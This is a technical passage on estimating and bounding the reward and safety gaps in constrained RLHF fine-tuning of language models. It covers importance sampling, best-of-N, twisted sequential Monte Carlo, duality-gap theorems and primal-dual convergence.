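Suppose the combined scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Reweighting by exp(s/β) raises the mean by 1/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions is 1/(2β²) nats. The optimal value is therefore 1/β − β/(2β²) = 1/(2β) above the reference policy's mean score.

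| β | KL divergence of optimum from reference | Exponential of that | True optimal value, above the reference mean | Average estimate from 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 3,000 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5.00 | 2.13 |

The plug-in method uses importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. The third column is there because Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove, in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, that in fairly general conditions the sample size must be roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, a typical response from π* is about e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times more probable under π* than under the reference policy, so it takes around 3,000 draws from the reference policy to find the kind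 of response that π* usually gives.

These figures are only orders of magnitude, and they apply to each prompt separately because every prompt has its own Z. For a normalising constant such as Z, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required sample size lies between exp(KL − cσ) and exp(KL + cσ) for some moderately large c, where σ is the standard deviation of the log probability ratio under the target. In the normal example, σ is 1/β, so at β = 0.25 one σ is 4 nats, or a factor of 55 in sample size.

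*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces that window with an exact condition. The estimate is consistent if and only if the probability ratio of a response drawn from the target, divided by the sample size, tends to zero in probability. The paper states the result for rare-event probabilities, but the estimate of Z has the same form. When the log-ratio has an unbounded upper tail, as in the normal example, the sample size must outgrow exp(KL) by a factor much larger than e^σ. So 3,000 responses is a somewhat optimistic figure for β = 0.25, and with that many the estimate still averages about 1.8 instead of 2.

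A calculation based on variance would have required far more responses, about e¹⁶ or 9 million at β = 0.25. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to rare, very large weights, which dominate the variance but have less influence on the KL divergence because it averages the logarithms of the weights. The variance can even be infinite when the KL divergence is finite.

A tenfold error in Z changes D by only β ln 10, or 0.23 at β = 0.1, so Z doesn't need to be highly accurate. Even so, sampling isn't accurate enough in the last row of the table, where a trillion responses per prompt would still leave the estimate about 0.6 too low.

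A better objection is that real scores are not normal. Reward models may have a practical ceiling, and if the reference policy reaches it with probability p, the optimum at that prompt is at most ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy. If one response in a thousand reaches the ceiling, the limit is 6.9 nats, and a few thousand samples might be enough. A rate that high seems plausible for short answers but much less so for long ones, where quality depends on hundreds of tokens. A developer can't settle the question from 128 responses.

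### Checking the weights

The usual check is the effective sample size, 1/Σw², computed for each prompt from the weights in step 4. It equals I when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends monitoring it. In the normal example at β = 0.1, one of the 128 responses usually has most of the weight, so the effective sample size is low, which correctly indicates a problem.

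The check uses only the responses in the sample, so it can't detect an important response that the sample misses. For example, the reference policy might give one unusual response to a prompt once in a million times, while all its other responses have the same combined score. At β = 0.1, the unusual response needs a score only 1.4 points higher than the others for π* to give it half the time. A sample of 128 will almost certainly miss it. The sampled responses then all have equal weights, and the effective sample size is 128, the maximum. D̂ is too low by only β ln 2 ≈ 0.07, but the estimated utility leaves out half of the responses π* would give. If the unusual response is unsafe and has a very high reward, the estimated rate of unsafe responses at the optimum could be zero when the true rate is one half.

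This adapts a counterexample that Chatterjee and Diaconis give against a check of their own. They propose looking at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if that share is below a threshold such as 0.01. They prove that a small share is necessary for convergence, and argue that it is also sufficient in many natural problems, but the counterexample shows that it isn't always. (With 128 responses the share can't be below 0.0078, so a sample of that size would pass only if its weights were almost equal.)

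Their objection to the standard variance check is stronger. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, even though some problems need arbitrarily large samples. The sample size in their proof is impractically large, so the objection is theoretical. They suspect but have not proved that checks based on normalised weights, including the effective sample size, have the same flaw.

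A low effective sample size is therefore good evidence that the estimate is unreliable, but a high one is only weak evidence that it is reliable. Recomputing D̂ from 32, 64 and 128 of the same responses also helps. The average estimate at a fixed λ cannot fall as responses are added, so a steady rise shows that some bias remains. This check also misses the one-in-a-million response.

### Why a stable λ can be wrong

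Huang and colleagues also tested how much data the estimate of λ needs. With 128 responses per prompt, λ̂ settled after about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With 1,000 prompts but fewer than about 100 responses to each, λ̂ was too high, especially when the margin was large. They advise developers to focus more on the number of responses per prompt than on the number of prompts.

That is good advice, but their evidence for "too high" is a comparison with the value at larger samples, and λ̂ can appear to have converged while it is still far from λ*. Suppose that reward and safety are independent standard normal variables, that the constraint requires average safety to rise by 1, and that β = 0.1. Reweighting raises average safety by λ/β, so λ* is 0.1, and J(π*) is 4.95 above the reference policy's average reward. With 128 responses per prompt and many prompts, the plug-in method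 gives λ̂ ≈ 0.42 and estimates that J(π*) is only about 1.93 above that average. With a thousand prompts, λ̂ would vary by only a few hundredths between runs, and doubling the responses to 256 would lower it only to about 0.38, which is still nearly four times λ*.

This happens because a small sample limits how much reweighting can improve safety. Once the weights concentrate on one or two responses per prompt, raising λ changes little, so reaching the required margin takes a larger λ than the true multiplier. The three-response example shows an extreme case at b = 0.9, where the true multiplier is 2.17. With four sampled responses per prompt, one prompt in 16 has only unsafe responses in its sample, so no reweighting can bring average utility above 0.875, and D̂ keeps falling as λ grows. With five, a finite λ minimizes D̂, but it is about 2.85.

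The weighted average utility can't be used to detect a bad sample. When λ̂ is positive, the search stops where that average is zero, so the estimated optimum always appears to meet its constraint exactly.

If the bias in D̂ is the same at every λ, the minimum is at the right λ but its value is too low. Huang and colleagues' second algorithm, PECAN, is meant for developers who have preference data but no reward or safety model. The developers first tune one model for helpfulness alone and another for safety alone, then use the logarithm of each model's probability ratio to the reference policy as a score. This recovers each score up to an unknown constant for each prompt. The constants do not affect where the minimum over λ lies, so PECAN drops them and can estimate λ* but not J(π*).

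Huang and colleagues' predictions closely match their trained models, which seems surprising given that the sample may be far too small. One explanation is that 128 responses are enough to estimate the optimum. Another is that training has the same limits as the estimate. The networks learned from pairs of existing responses, so training also had little chance of finding rare responses that π* would favour. The match is good evidence that the plug-in method predicts what this kind of training will produce, but much weaker evidence about π*. The differences between prediction and measurement are true utility gaps only if the predictions are right about π*.

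### Sampling from a closer policy

Since the difficulty depends on the distance between the target and the sampling distribution, it makes sense to sample from something closer to the target than the reference policy. The tuned policy π is an obvious candidate. For each of its responses, compute

a = r + λh − β ln(π/π_ref)

and take β times the logarithm of the mean of exp(a/β) over several responses to the same prompt. This is another estimate of D(λ) that is too low on average, but the sample it needs depends on the divergence of π_λ from π.

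With one response per prompt, the estimate averages J(π) + λE_π[h]. As the number of responses grows, this average rises towards D(λ) by a total of β KL(π ‖ π_λ), which at λ* is the divergence term in the reward gap. Any rise is therefore evidence of a shortfall. For the cautious policy at λ = ln 2, the average goes from 0.968 with one response to 1.022 with two, a rise of 0.054 out of a true divergence of 0.131. However, a policy tuned to be safe or predictable may almost never give some of the responses that π* gives often, and then this estimate fails in the same way as before.

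Huang and colleagues note that PECAN can similarly estimate λ* with samples from the model tuned only for helpfulness, so the weights have to account only for safety.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Plain importance sampling scores a response only once it is complete, so most of the computation goes into responses with negligible weight. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) redirects that computation during generation. Its method extends a set of partial responses one token at a time. A learned function, called a twist, estimates how much weight each partial response will probably have when complete. At intervals, the method copies promising partial responses and discards poor ones. Multiplying the average weights from each stage gives an estimate of Z.

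This estimate is unbiased even with poor twists, because the last stage uses the true scores, but poor twists make it noisier. Its logarithm is again too low on average, so it gives a lower bound on D(λ). With good twists, this bound can be much tighter for the same number of responses.

Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound, which needs one exact sample from the target distribution for each prompt. The calculation is the same, except that the exact sample is always kept during the copying and discarding. This ensures that at least one response is of the kind the target favours, so the logarithm is too high on average instead of too low. The simplest version, with no copying or discarding, is easy to work out for the three-response example at λ = ln 2.

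| Responses per prompt | Average lower bound | True value | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.069 | 1.099 | 1.127 |
| 2 | 1.084 | 1.099 | 1.113 |

The distance between the two bounds limits how far the sampler can be from the target, so a narrow interval would be convincing evidence, but the exact sample is hard to get. Zhao and colleagues can get one when the target is the distribution of responses given some observation, such as a star rating that they simulate from the response. A target defined by a combined reward and safety score usually doesn't have this form. Rejection sampling can also produce an exact sample, by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability exp((s − s_max)/β), where s_max is the highest possible score. In the example, it accepts three responses in four. At β = 0.1, if the highest possible score is 2 points above the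 optimal value for that prompt, it accepts about two in a billion.

Without exact samples, one can only improve the lower bound on ln Z, which requires training twists for each λ. This bound can't replace the duality certificate, which needs an upper bound on J(π*), but it can still show that a tuned policy falls short. Zhao and colleagues point out that computing a policy's KL divergence from its target requires ln Z, so a lower bound on ln Z gives a lower bound on that divergence.

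### Best-of-N as a stand-in

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no training, so it is a convenient stand-in for the optimum. For a constrained problem, the score is r + λh, with λ adjusted until the chosen responses meet the safety margin.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to use best-of-N to estimate the constrained optimum. It compares best-of-N with the policy that earns the most reward within a KL budget of Δ nats. When N = exp(Δ), the two policies have asymptotically equal rewards as responses get longer, and the KL divergence between them becomes small. The proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently of the others and that the reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens. Neither assumption holds for a real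 language model, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Without those assumptions, they also prove that if a policy stays within the KL budget and its reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most a multiple of ε. A policy that matches the optimum's reward within the same KL budget therefore produces nearly the same distribution of responses.

The formula N = exp(Δ) brings back the familiar problem. An optimum 50 nats away would need 5 × 10²¹ responses for each answer.

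When best-of-N meets the constraint, its regularised reward is still a useful lower bound on J(π*), because no policy that meets the constraint can exceed J(π*). Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, with equality when scores are continuous, as in the normal example. Using this figure in place of the true divergence can only lower the bound, so there is no need to estimate the divergence. In the normal example at β = 1, the best choice is N = 3, which gives 0.41 against an optimum of 0.50. At β = 0.25, N in the thousands gives about 1.8 against 2. At β = 0.1, N = 128 gives 2.21, well short of the optimum of 5 but slightly better than the plug-in estimate from the same number of responses.

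Yang and colleagues note that, in practice, best-of-N often achieves higher reward than more sophisticated methods at the same KL divergence. If a tuned policy has lower regularised reward than a feasible best-of-16 policy, its reward gap is at least the difference between the two. This comparison seems worth running on every tuned model, since it needs only 16 responses per prompt.

### Other brackets on J(π*)

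The reward of any policy that meets the constraint is a lower bound on J(π*), so the best feasible policy from all previous training runs can serve as a benchmark without further training. If a developer picks the best of 50 runs on the same test prompts, its score will be partly luck, so the developer should measure it again on fresh prompts. If the chosen policy slightly violates the constraint, its reward may also exceed J(π*), by up to λ* times the violation. Even with both problems solved, the benchmark can't reveal a shortfall that every run shares. If all 50 runs miss the same kind of response, the best of them will appear to have no reward gap.

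The simplest upper bound is the highest possible reward, since the KL penalty can only lower the objective. In the three-response example this bound is 1.79, while the true value is 1.099. Using the constraint gives a tighter bound, because D(λ) is never above the highest possible value of r + λh, which is 1.24 at λ ≈ 0.55. The value 1.24 is also the best average raw reward of any policy that meets the constraint, so the remaining error comes entirely from ignoring the KL penalty. For a language model the bound is likely to be very loose, and there is often no known maximum reward. The highest score in a sample is not a bound, because an unseen response could score higher. Clipping the reward at a fixed ceiling gives a valid bound, but it changes the problem and therefore π*.

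On a small problem, a developer can compute the constrained optimum exactly instead of estimating it. They can restrict each prompt to a short list of allowed responses, compute the responses' probabilities under the reference policy, rescale these to sum to one, and solve for λ* and π*. After training the same network on this restricted problem, they can calculate both gaps exactly, which can reveal a faulty training algorithm. They can also measure the plug-in method's bias by drawing samples from the list and comparing D̂ with the exact answer. These tests don't show how well the algorithm would work on the full problem, where much of the difficulty is finding good responses among a vast number.

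For a real model, it seems most practical to use the best feasible policy or best-of-N, whichever is higher, as a lower bound and a plug-in estimate of D(λ) as a provisional upper bound. The upper bound is provisional because a poor sample can make the estimate too low. The estimate is certainly too low if it is below the lower bound by more than the sampling error.

### Estimates made during training

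Some training methods estimate the optimal value as part of their objective, so they might provide an estimate of J(π*) with little extra computation. They start from the equation behind the training check in the previous section: for the optimal policy, the reward minus β ln(π/π_ref) equals β ln Z, the prompt's optimal value. The methods in the sources below have no safety constraint, but r + λh could replace the reward.

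Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) trains a second network to predict the optimal value while it trains the policy, and penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) argue in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* that training both networks together is unstable and that errors in the predicted value can bias the policy. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), computes the value from the rewards of the logged responses to each prompt. It outperformed DRO and two other baselines in their experiments.

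RPO's estimate of the value would nevertheless make a poor benchmark, because it gives almost no information about J(π*). For each prompt, it sums π_ref(y) exp(r/β) over the logged responses, whereas the plug-in method averages exp(r/β). If the responses are distinct, this sum covers only part of Z, and a minute part for long texts. If each of four logged responses has a probability of e^(−100) under the reference policy, the estimated value is around 100β too low. The resulting target policy assigns all its probability to those four responses. Training may still work well, since the network stops far short of this target and the ranking of the responses is right.

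DRO's learned value does not have this flaw, but it is not a bound in either direction. The average of r + λh − β ln(π/π_ref) is below D(λ) when the responses come from π and above it when they come from π_λ. DRO trains on logged responses, and if these come from some other source, the average could be above or below D(λ).

The multi-shot method of Zhang and colleagues adjusts λ after each round of training based on the network's own safety, so it doesn't require an estimate of the optimal value. J(π*) therefore remains unknown.

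*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) re-estimates λ for every token as the model writes its response. Repeated descent steps at each token would be too slow, so the method, SITAlign, approximates the dual function with a quadratic around λ = 0 and computes the quadratic's minimum directly. The paper bounds the resulting shortfall in the Lagrangian, which combines reward and constraints, so the bound does not separate the reward gap from the utility gap.

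In the three-response example, the same shortcut overshoots. At λ = 0, D has slope −0.6 and second derivative 0.64, so a single jump goes to λ = 0.6/0.64 ≈ 0.94, well beyond the correct 0.69. The policy at that multiplier gives the unsafe answer 38% of the time instead of 50%, and loses about 0.2 in regularised reward. However, D(0.94) = 1.128 is still a fairly tight upper bound on J(π*), exceeding it by only 0.03.

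## Theoretical bounds on the two gaps

Because J(π*) is hard to estimate, a proof that training must end close to π* would be valuable. Zhang and colleagues prove such a result under the assumption that the reward and safety scores are correct. They show that R-OPT and U-OPT are both at most a constant times √ν, where the parametrisation gap ν measures how badly the network can fail to imitate a policy. The proof shows how a network's limitations cause errors in reward and safety, but for plausible inputs the bounds are far too loose to be useful.

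### The parametrisation gap

A network has parametrisation gap ν if, for every policy π, some setting of its weights gives a policy that meets two conditions on every prompt:

- The absolute differences between its response probabilities and those of π add up to at most ν.
- Its KL divergence from the reference policy differs from that of π by at most ν.

At ν = 0.01, the two policies agree on the probability of an unsafe answer to within half a percentage point, whatever the prompt.

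Zhang and colleagues expect ν to be small because large transformers can approximate any function and because aligned models stay close to the reference policy. But the approximation theorems concern networks that may grow without limit, whereas in their experiments they froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Elenter and colleagues, who use a similar constant for classifiers, acknowledge that its exact value is generally hard to find.

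Taken literally, the definition rules out a small ν for any real language model. If ν is below 1, the network must be able to imitate every policy that always gives one fixed response to each prompt, which means giving that response more than half the time on every prompt. Each of these policies therefore needs a different setting of the weights. With only two candidate responses per prompt, n prompts allow 2ⁿ such policies, so the weights must hold at least n bits. Seven billion 16-bit weights hold about 10¹¹ bits, far fewer than the roughly 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows.

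The proofs only require the network to approximate a few policies, all of the reweighted form π_λ, so ν can be defined as the error in approximating those. It might then be small, but it can't be measured because nobody can sample from π_λ for a real model.

### How the network changes the dual function

Let D_p(λ) be the largest value of J(π) + λ E_π[h] that the network can reach. It can't exceed D(λ), which is the maximum over all distributions. Let M be the largest absolute value of any reward or constraint utility. The policy that imitates π_λ loses at most Mν in average reward and Mλν in priced utility, and pays at most βν more in KL penalty. So D_p(λ) is below D(λ) by at most

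e(λ) = (M + β + Mλ)ν

With several constraints, λ in this formula is the sum of the multipliers. The rest of the theory depends on ν only through this imitation loss.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the network's duality gap, the difference between the minimum of D_p and the best regularised reward of any network policy that meets the constraint. The proof starts from the best distribution for a slightly stricter problem, in which the required utility is raised by Mν. Imitating this distribution with a network policy lowers utility by at most Mν, so the policy still meets the original constraint. The duality gap is therefore at most e(λ_ν), where λ_ν is the optimal multiplier for the stricter problem.

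*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* has a similar bound without the KL term. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) also tightens the constraints, but uses "parameterization gap" for the difference in optimal values rather than for the imitation error.

Theorem 2 shows that the minimum of D_p is at most e(λ_p) below J(π*) and at most e(λ_ν) above it, where λ_p is the multiplier that minimises D_p. The e(λ_ν) in the upper bound can be replaced by zero, because D_p never exceeds D and the minimum of D is J(π*).

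### Where the square root comes from

All the errors so far are of order ν, but they are errors in optimal values. R-OPT and U-OPT describe a particular policy, and the policy can change much more even when the error in value is small.

The dual function D is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at λ*. If μ is its second derivative there, moving λ away from λ* by δ raises D by about μδ²/2. D_p lies below D by at most e(λ), so its lowest point can be anywhere that D has risen by no more than that. This gives

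|λ_p − λ*| ≤ √(2e(λ_p)/μ)

In the three-response example μ is about 1, so an error of 0.01 in the height of the curve could move its lowest point by 0.14. (Zhang and colleagues set μ equal to the second derivative at λ* exactly. In the example this is slightly too high, because the second derivative falls on both sides of λ*.)

A second square root appears even when the multiplier is right. By the derivation of π*, any policy's shortfall from D(λ) is β KL(π ‖ π_λ), and the network's best policy has a shortfall of at most e(λ). Let L be an upper bound on the second derivative of D. The strong concavity of the frontier, which Zhang and colleagues derive from L, then gives for any policy

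(average utility of π − average utility of π_λ)² ≤ 2Lβ KL(π ‖ π_λ)

This inequality is quite tight. In the example, where L = 1, it bounds the utility gap at 0.62 for the unconstrained optimum, whose true gap is 0.6, and at 0.51 for the cautious policy, whose true gap is 0.5. Any serious looseness must therefore come from e(λ) or from a poor value of L.

### The bounds for one-shot and multi-shot training

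One-shot training maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. For the resulting policy, the appendix proof of Theorem 4 gives

U-OPT ≤ √(2L e(λ*))

R-OPT ≤ λ* √(2L e(λ*)) + e(λ*)

The theorem in the main text omits the factor λ* in front of the square root. The factor is needed because the square root is in units of safety and λ* converts it into units of reward. It also follows from the formula for the reward gap, β KL(π ‖ π*) + λ* × utility gap, where the first term is at most e(λ*) and the second is at most λ* times U-OPT. Without the factor, the printed bound is looser than necessary if λ* is below 1 and stronger than the proof supports if λ* is above 1.

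Multi-shot training looks for λ_p instead. Theorem 3 covers a policy that maximises the network's Lagrangian there:

U-OPT ≤ 2√(L̂ e(λ_p)), where L̂ = L + L²/μ

R-OPT ≤ 2λ_p √(L̂ e(λ_p)) + e(λ_ν)

L̂ combines two errors. The multiplier is off by up to √(2e(λ_p)/μ), and each unit of that can change utility by up to L. The network also fails to match π_λ at its own multiplier. Elenter and colleagues' earlier bound for classifiers has the same structure, with the ratio L/μ governing the size of the first error. (For a policy with less reward than π*, the proof of Theorem 3 gives e(λ_p) as the last term rather than e(λ_ν), so a safe reading uses the larger of the two.)

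Plugging in numbers shows how loose the bounds are. The values below are illustrative, though β matches the experiments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Largest absolute value of a reward or constraint utility | 30 |
| β | Weight of the KL penalty | 0.1 |
| ν | Parametrisation gap | 0.01 |
| λ*, λ_p, λ_ν | Optimal multipliers for all distributions, for the network, and for the stricter problem | 1 |
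| L | Upper bound on the second derivative of D, here a score variance of 25 divided by β | 250 |
| μ | Second derivative of D at λ* | 250 |
| e | Imitation loss, (M + β + Mλ)ν | 0.601 |

The one-shot bounds are 17.3 for U-OPT and 17.9 for R-OPT, and the multi-shot bounds are 34.7 and 35.3. Zhang and colleagues tested required safety gains of 3 to 9 points, so even the one-shot bound on U-OPT is almost twice the largest gain. The measured shortfalls were under 3 points. Reducing the one-shot bound on U-OPT to 1 point would require a ν of about 0.00003.

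L affects the bounds almost as much as ν does. Huang and colleagues' safety predictions imply a second derivative of about 7, which would lower the one-shot utility bound to 2.9, small enough to be informative. But those predictions may be based on too few responses to show the true variance under π_λ.

A worst-case L makes the bound useless. L should be G²/β, where G is the largest absolute value of a safety score, because a score that is G half the time and −G the other half has a variance of G². Huang and colleagues give G/β instead. With G = 30 and β = 0.1, L is 9,000 and the utility bound is 104, but two averages between −30 and 30 can't differ by more than 60.

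The same argument gives a much tighter bound on the frontier gap. For a policy trained at any λ, the frontier gap is at most β KL(π ‖ π_λ), which is at most e(λ), with no square root. In the illustration, this bound is 0.6 points of reward. The theory therefore gives fairly good assurance that the network's best policy earns nearly the most reward possible for its level of safety, but very little about how safe that policy will be.

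### Why the bounds do not rank the methods

The multi-shot bound is at least twice the one-shot bound when λ_p and λ* are equal, because L is never smaller than μ. This does not show that one-shot training is better, since multi-shot training has the smaller utility gap in a small example where both can be solved exactly.

The table uses the three-response example and the limited network from the first section, which must give the safe answer and the refusal equal probabilities. It assumes that both methods maximise the network's Lagrangian perfectly and uses ν = 0.17, where ν is the error in imitating the policies that these bounds depend on.

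| | One-shot | Multi-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Chance of unsafe answer | 51.5% | 50% |
| U-OPT | 0.029 | 0 |
| R-OPT | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Theoretical bound on U-OPT | 1.2 | 2.4 |

One-shot training uses a multiplier that would be right for a better network than the one being trained, so the trained network violates the constraint. This violation is part of the reason its R-OPT is smaller than that of multi-shot training, which raises the multiplier until the network meets the constraint. Both bounds exceed 1, the largest U-OPT possible in this problem, and they rank the methods in the wrong order.

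Multi-shot training does well here for a general reason that Theorem 3 does not use. If only one policy maximises the network's Lagrangian at λ_p, the slope of D_p at λ_p is that policy's average utility. If λ_p is positive and minimises D_p, this slope is zero, so the policy meets the constraint exactly. When the constraint also binds for π*, U-OPT is zero, however large ν is.

Theorem 4 also assumes that λ* is known exactly. Developers have to estimate it, and in the previous section's normal example, the estimate from 128 responses was about four times too high. With L = 250, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier can shift average utility by up to 2.5 points.

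### When several policies maximise the Lagrangian

A network can have several maximisers at λ_p. Elenter and colleagues note that this is typical of non-convex problems and that some maximisers may violate the constraints. In the cosine example from the first section, one of the tied endpoints satisfies the constraint and the other violates it, and training on the penalised objective does not favour either.

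*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* asserts that at least one of the tied solutions is feasible, and Zhang and colleagues argue the same in their proof of Theorem 1. Neither result implies that training will find a feasible one. The argument of Zhang and colleagues is also invalid when there are several constraints. They reason that if every maximiser violated some constraint, no mixture of the maximisers' utilities could equal zero. But if one maximiser has utilities (1, −1) and another has (−1, 1), both violate a constraint, and an equal mixture has utilities (0, 0). Theorem 1 still holds, because the rest of its proof does not use the claim that a feasible maximiser exists.

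The bound in Theorem 3 applies to whichever maximiser training finds. It guarantees only that the policy's utility is close to that of π*, so the policy may still violate the constraint.

Another assumption, which seems mild, is that the network contains a policy that exceeds every requirement by more than Mν, or 0.3 points in the illustration. The curvature assumption is harder to judge, because it requires D to be strongly convex in a neighbourhood of λ* that already contains λ_p, and so assumes some of the closeness that is to be proved. This is harmless when ν is small enough, since a convex function that curves upwards near its minimum can't fall again further away.

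Strict safety requirements reduce the curvature and weaken the guarantee. In the three-response example, raising the margin from 0 to 0.9 lowers μ from 1 to 0.19, because the optimum almost always gives responses with the same safety score. L̂ rises from 2 to 6.3, which by itself makes the multi-shot bound 77% larger.

### Imperfect training and the best round

Theorems 3 and 4 assume that training maximises the Lagrangian exactly. In practice each round of multi-shot training is one epoch of DPO, and the safety estimate that adjusts the multiplier is noisy. Let η be the step size for the multiplier, S² a bound on the average squared size of the noisy gradient, and ε the most by which a round's policy can fall short of D_p. The combined optimisation error is

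δ = ηS²/2 + ε

Zhang and colleagues show that, with enough rounds, some multiplier λ_best has D_p(λ_best) within δ of the minimum. Theorem 5 then puts D_p(λ_best) between e(λ_best) below J(π*) and δ + e(λ_ν) above it. Theorem 6 bounds the two metrics:

U-OPT ≤ 2√(L̂ e(λ_best) + 2δ/μ)

R-OPT ≤ 2λ_best √(L̂ e(λ_best) + 2δ/μ) + e(λ̃)

Here λ̃ is the larger of λ_ν and λ_best. The proof does not quite support these formulas. An error in the multiplier has to be multiplied by L to become an error in utility, so the term 2δ/μ should be L²δ/μ. The reward bound should also include a separate δ, which disappears between two lines of the proof.

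With the illustrative values and δ = 0.6, the printed utility bound stays at 34.7, as if imperfect training had no effect, while the corrected bound is 42.4.

Theorem 6 also covers only a policy that exactly maximises the Lagrangian at λ_best, which imperfect training does not produce. The utility bound extends easily to a policy that falls short of D_p by ε, because that policy falls short of D by at most e(λ) + ε and the inequality between utility and KL divergence still applies to it. However, this extension does not make ε measurable. DPO minimises a different loss instead of maximising the Lagrangian, and the two objectives are sure to agree only when the network can represent the best distribution.

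In practice, choosing the round with the lowest recorded value as the best one can select the worst training run, because poor training lowers that value. The result for λ_best also assumes unlimited rounds, but the experiments with one constraint used four.

### Why updates can circle the optimum

Many methods, including Safe RLHF, alternate small updates to the policy and the multiplier instead of fully training the policy before each change to the multiplier. These primal-dual updates can keep circling the optimum, so a guarantee may hold for an average of the policies but not for the last one.

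*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, by Li, Ju and Shroff, illustrates this with a bilinear problem. In its simplest form, one player chooses x to maximise the product xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

where both right-hand sides use the old values. Each update moves the point at right angles to the line from the origin, so it turns around the solution and drifts outwards. The distance from the origin grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with α = 0.1, the point completes a lap in about 63 steps and finishes 37% further away. Yet the average position over the lap is only about 0.06 from the origin.

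In constrained fine-tuning, the policy and the multiplier correspond to the two variables of the bilinear problem, and the rotation appears as the repeated overshooting described earlier. The risk of cycling is lower than in the bilinear problem because fine-tuning has a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back and damps the cycle.

In a second example from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and may give the better one at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, which makes that policy optimal. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the standard method oscillates and never settles.

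The step size causes this. Near the optimum, simultaneous updates with equal steps spiral outwards if the step is larger than β/(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24, and inwards if it is smaller. The standard method would therefore converge with a step of 0.1, though slowly. A smaller β lowers the threshold, so weak regularisation makes the instability worse.

One-shot training avoids the cycle by fixing the multiplier before it trains the policy. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on D converges to λ* and that the error shrinks geometrically once it is small. Multi-shot training also avoids this kind of cycle if it trains the policy fully in each round, but the policy can still jump between tied maximisers.

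### Guarantees for the average

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove averaged bounds for two primal-dual methods that learn directly from human judgements. They study an agent that acts over an unlimited number of steps, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Their first method asks people to compare trajectories starting from every state and every possible action. After T rounds, its average reward gap is at most a constant times

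1/√T + √(ln K/K) + γ^H/(1 − γ)

K is the number of people who judge each comparison, and H is the length at which the method cuts off each trajectory. More training shrinks only the first term. The other two are errors that remain because feedback is limited and the method ignores later steps. The bound on the violation has the same form.

The second method changes the policy slightly in a random direction, and people judge which version behaves better. It needs far fewer comparisons, but its training term is d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of states times the number of actions. Cutting that term to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for the first method. The residual errors also grow with d. In a simulation with 10 states and 4 actions, the second method converged much more slowly than the first, as the theory predicts.

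These results have little bearing on R-OPT and U-OPT for a language model. The objective has no KL penalty, so its optimum is not π*. The policy is a table with an entry for every state and action. Liu and colleagues also average utility over the rounds before measuring the violation, so safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones.

An averaged guarantee becomes a guarantee about a deployed system if the system keeps every round's policy and chooses one at random for each request. In the earlier example, training alternates between a policy 0.6 below the required utility and one 0.6 above it. Using each for half the requests produces responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which is exactly π*. Elenter and colleagues object that storing a growing sequence of models is impractical and that randomisation makes decisions harder to explain. Storage is less of a problem with LoRA, because the policies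 differ only in a small set of weights, but the objection about explanation still applies.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Developers usually deploy the last policy, so a guarantee for it is more useful. Li and colleagues obtain one with optimistic updates, which use an estimate of the next gradient. The method takes a trial step from the current policy and multiplier, using information from the previous round. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using information from the trial.

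A common shortcut replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the bilinear problem with α = 0.1, this leaves the point about a quarter closer to the solution after a lap, instead of 37% further away.

Over all distributions, Li and colleagues prove that after t rounds

KL(π* ‖ π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ C ρ^t

for a constant C and some ρ below 1. The error therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, and the bound applies to the last policy. It also controls U-OPT, which Pinsker's inequality limits to M√(2 KL(π* ‖ π_t)). With M = 30, the divergence must fall to about 0.00014 nats before this guarantees a U-OPT of 0.5.

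For a network, the bound also includes a residual error that more training does not remove. One term in this residual is proportional to the error in each update divided by p_min², where p_min is the smallest probability that any policy in the class gives to any response. This term may be tolerable with two possible responses, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of 100 tokens. p_min is then at most about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, so no achievable update error would make the bound useful.

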